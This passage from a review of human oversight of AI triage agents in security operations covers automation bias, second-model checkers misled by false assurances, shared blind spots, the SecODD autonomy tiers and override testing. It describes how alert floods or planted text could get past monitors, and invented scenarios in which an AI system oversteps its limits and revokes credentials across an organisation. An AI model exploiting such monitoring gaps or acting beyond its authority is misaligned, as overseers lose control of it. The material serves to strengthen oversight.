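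Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation with 88 students. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had experienced the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. After the early failure, students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they still checked thoroughly.

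Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked every reading they needed. The other five had opened them all, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Supervisors who are required to review alerts could also open them without taking in the contents, unless they also have to answer a question about what the alert contains.

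*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* claims that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and these experiments help to explain why. Practice with an aid that never failed left most of Bahner's students unprepared for its first miss. The review also claims that training cannot prevent automation bias, which looks too strong given Reichenbach's result, although that result depends on only 11 errors.

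General teaching about AI seems to be a weaker remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered diagnoses, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The physicians who received the altered diagnoses scored 14 percentage points lower. The course was not enough to prevent this, but the trial can't show how much it helped because there was no untrained group for comparison.

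Warnings take even less effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute found that warning people about AI errors made them less likely to absorb an AI's biases in medical decision tasks. But a warning did little for the students who overlooked the aid's first miss, so a SOC should not rely on warnings alone.

It is unclear how often supervisors would need to repeat failure training. The students saw the test failures within hours of the earlier ones, but a supervisor may go months without seeing one. The case for starting the training early is stronger, since *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later.

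### Adjusting review to the supervisor's workload

Compulsory reviews and first judgements take attention that supervisors may not have during a real attack. Conklin and colleagues propose that software should estimate how busy the supervisor is and adjust the amount of review accordingly. On a submarine, the software would use data the vessel already records. More than 15 other vessels nearby, three or more manoeuvres in the past hour or a powered-up weapon would each indicate a high load.

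The software would separately estimate the submarine's exposure to attack, which rises when its communications links are active. It would hide more low-value alerts when load is high, but show the sailor alerts it would otherwise hide when exposure is high. Depending on the risk and the sailor's capacity, it could handle an alert itself and log the decision, show the sailor only the riskiest step in its reasoning, or ask for a full review. With a working link, it could also pass the alert to experts ashore.

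One risk is that the software takes over most when the supervisor is least able to check it. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge this, and would require periodic reviews and keep every hidden alert for later audit. An attacker might also exploit the adjustment by setting off many alerts, because the estimate of the sailor's capacity includes the number of alerts, and a surge might cause the software to hide more of them.

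This proposal is untested. Conklin and colleagues' central claim is a hypothesis that data about the surroundings predict how well people review alerts, and their thresholds still need calibration. A SOC could test the idea by injecting the same kinds of fault on busy and quiet shifts and recording the number of open incidents and people on duty. If those numbers predicted missed faults no better than the agent's own confidence did, the adjustment would not be worth building.

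### A second AI model as checker

A second AI model could check far more closed alerts than a person can, but *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) gives reason to be careful about what that model reads first. The study examined language models that look for security flaws in code with the help of notes from an analysis tool. It used 916 pairs of code samples, each with a flawed version and a repaired one. Some notes gave a false assurance, claiming that the code had a safety check it lacked, and others gave a false alarm, claiming that an existing check was missing.

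False assurances lowered the share of flaws that models detected by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. One DeepSeek model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked the same model to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually find the error in an assurance, but often had not checked.

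A triage agent's "harmless" verdict is an assurance too, so a checker that reads the agent's explanation first may accept it. Telling the checker to be sceptical does not reliably prevent this. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy when given false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of code. On new code, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance.

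Using separate requests to check the claims and reach a verdict worked better. The first request asks the model to check every claim against the code. The second lists the claims that the code contradicts and asks for the verdict. On unseen code, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The method doubles the number of requests, and it may not work as well on security alerts, where the evidence may be missing from the logs.

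A checker can also advise the human supervisor instead of deciding alone. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a coloured light based on the average rating from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The group received both aids together, so the trial can't show whether the three models' ratings caused the higher scores.

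### When two checkers share a blind spot

If two checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of all wrong closures, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each misses 20%. If their misses are independent, ρ is 0 and only 4% get past both. At a ρ of 0.5, 12% do. At a ρ of 1, the figure is 20% and the second checker is useless.

Two checkers share a blind spot when they read the same incomplete logs, run on the same model, or are both misled by text that an attacker planted. The second checker can also copy the first one's mistake if it sees the first one's reasoning. Buying the second model from another company solves only the problem of using the same model. For example, the new model still can't find a login that is missing from both checkers' logs.

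In the ALERT-BENCH results, five approaches built on the same model missed the same 26 of 225 attack alerts. If they had missed attacks independently, at the rates Tsegai and colleagues measured, about nine alerts would have got past all five. Some of the 26 may have been hard for any checker, but an organisation that assumed independence would have underestimated the number of shared misses by a factor of nearly three.

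An organisation can inject faults to measure how often two checkers miss the same ones. Suppose each checker misses eight of 40 faults. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about one or two of the same faults. If they both miss the same six, the second checker catches only two of the eight faults the first missed.

### Limits on what the system may do alone

Sometimes a supervisor recognises a failure but lacks the authority or practice to stop it. An analyst without administrator rights, for example, would lack the authority to stop Microsoft's triage agent. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes rules for such situations, adapted from those for self-driving cars. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself. *SecODD* defines a defence system's domain by the machines and accounts it may touch, the times it may act, the sensitivity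 of the data, and the actions it may take.

They sort systems into three tiers according to those actions.

| Tier | What the system may do | What the organisation must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 1, advisory | Sort alerts and propose actions | Ordinary AI governance |
| 2, reversible | Contain a threat in a way that staff can undo within a set time | A risk assessment, logs, and tested ways to override and undo actions |
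| 3, high-impact | Revoke credentials, quarantine data, change policy across several clients | Formal authorisation, independent validation, and two people's approval for the most sensitive actions |

SecODD expresses human oversight as a probability:

P_int(s, t) = Pr[qualified override within τ | s, t]

Here, s is the system's current level of autonomy, t is the time, and τ is the longest acceptable delay. An organisation would estimate the probability from records of how quickly staff acknowledge requests, whether the override controls work and who is on call. Under the suggested settings, passing an audit requires 95% of overrides to happen within τ and the operator to have at least two independent ways to halt the system.

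At published intervals, staff would rehearse overriding the system and undoing its actions. If they failed to undo an action in a rehearsal, or took too long, the system would lose its permission to act alone until they passed a new test. This would give the organisation a strong reason to find problems beforehand, such as a night shift that doesn't have the password for the stop control.

A rehearsal of this kind begins when somebody says that the system has failed, so it doesn't measure whether supervisors would have noticed by themselves. Neither does a record that somebody clicked "acknowledge". To work out how often supervisors would override a silent failure in time, the organisation has to multiply the chance that they notice it early enough by the chance that they then complete the override. If they notice only 40% of injected faults early enough and complete 95% of rehearsed overrides,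 the result is 38%.

### Setting autonomy from a measured detection rate

SecODD does not use results from injected faults to set a system's permissions, but an organisation could. Let λ be the number of harmful mistakes a year, H the cost of each one that nobody reverses in time, and B the yearly loss the organisation will accept. If supervisors notice and reverse a share P of the mistakes, and those cost almost nothing, then

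λ(1 − P)H ≤ B, so P ≥ 1 − B/(λH)

Suppose a system wrongly revokes a group of accounts four times a year, each uncorrected mistake costs $50,000, and the company will accept an expected loss of $50,000 a year. Supervisors then have to notice and reverse at least 75% of the mistakes.

If the supervisors managed this for 16 of 20 injected faults, the company could not yet be confident that their true rate exceeds 75%. The observed rate would be 80%, but its 95% confidence interval extends down to 56%, at which the expected loss is $88,000. A test of 11 faults without a miss, for example, would give 95% confidence that the true rate exceeds 75%. Until it had such a result, the company could let the system propose revocations but not carry them out. It could restore this restriction if the rate fell in later tests.

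Testers have to measure the detection rate separately for each kind of mistake, since supervisors who notice wrongful lockouts may still overlook wrongly closed alerts. People who want the system to have more autonomy shouldn't choose the test faults, because easier faults would raise the rate.

Kang and colleagues evaluated SecODD only by reasoning through two invented scenarios. In one, the system mistakes an approved bulk file transfer for ransomware and isolates a critical server. Staff can undo the action in time, but the system has exceeded its limits because nobody accounted for the transfer when setting them. In the other, clocks drift after maintenance, valid one-time passwords stop working, and the system mistakes the failed logins for an attack. It revokes credentials across the organisation before anybody can approve or stop it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the passes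 and failures follow from their assumptions, not from measurements in a working SOC.

Both scenarios involve a system that does too much, so neither covers an agent that does too little by wrongly closing an alert. SecODD's examples of defensive responses do not include closing alerts either. A triage agent that only closed alerts would apparently belong in the advisory tier, which has the fewest requirements, although its mistakes are among the hardest to notice.

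### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a detection rate or requires anyone to test whether overseers notice injected faults.

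Article 14 would not normally cover a tool used solely for cybersecurity. It applies only to high-risk systems, which include safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supplies. Under Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but is not binding. A tool could also be high-risk because of a second function, such as evaluating employees' behaviour at work or shutting down pumps to keep a water plant safe.
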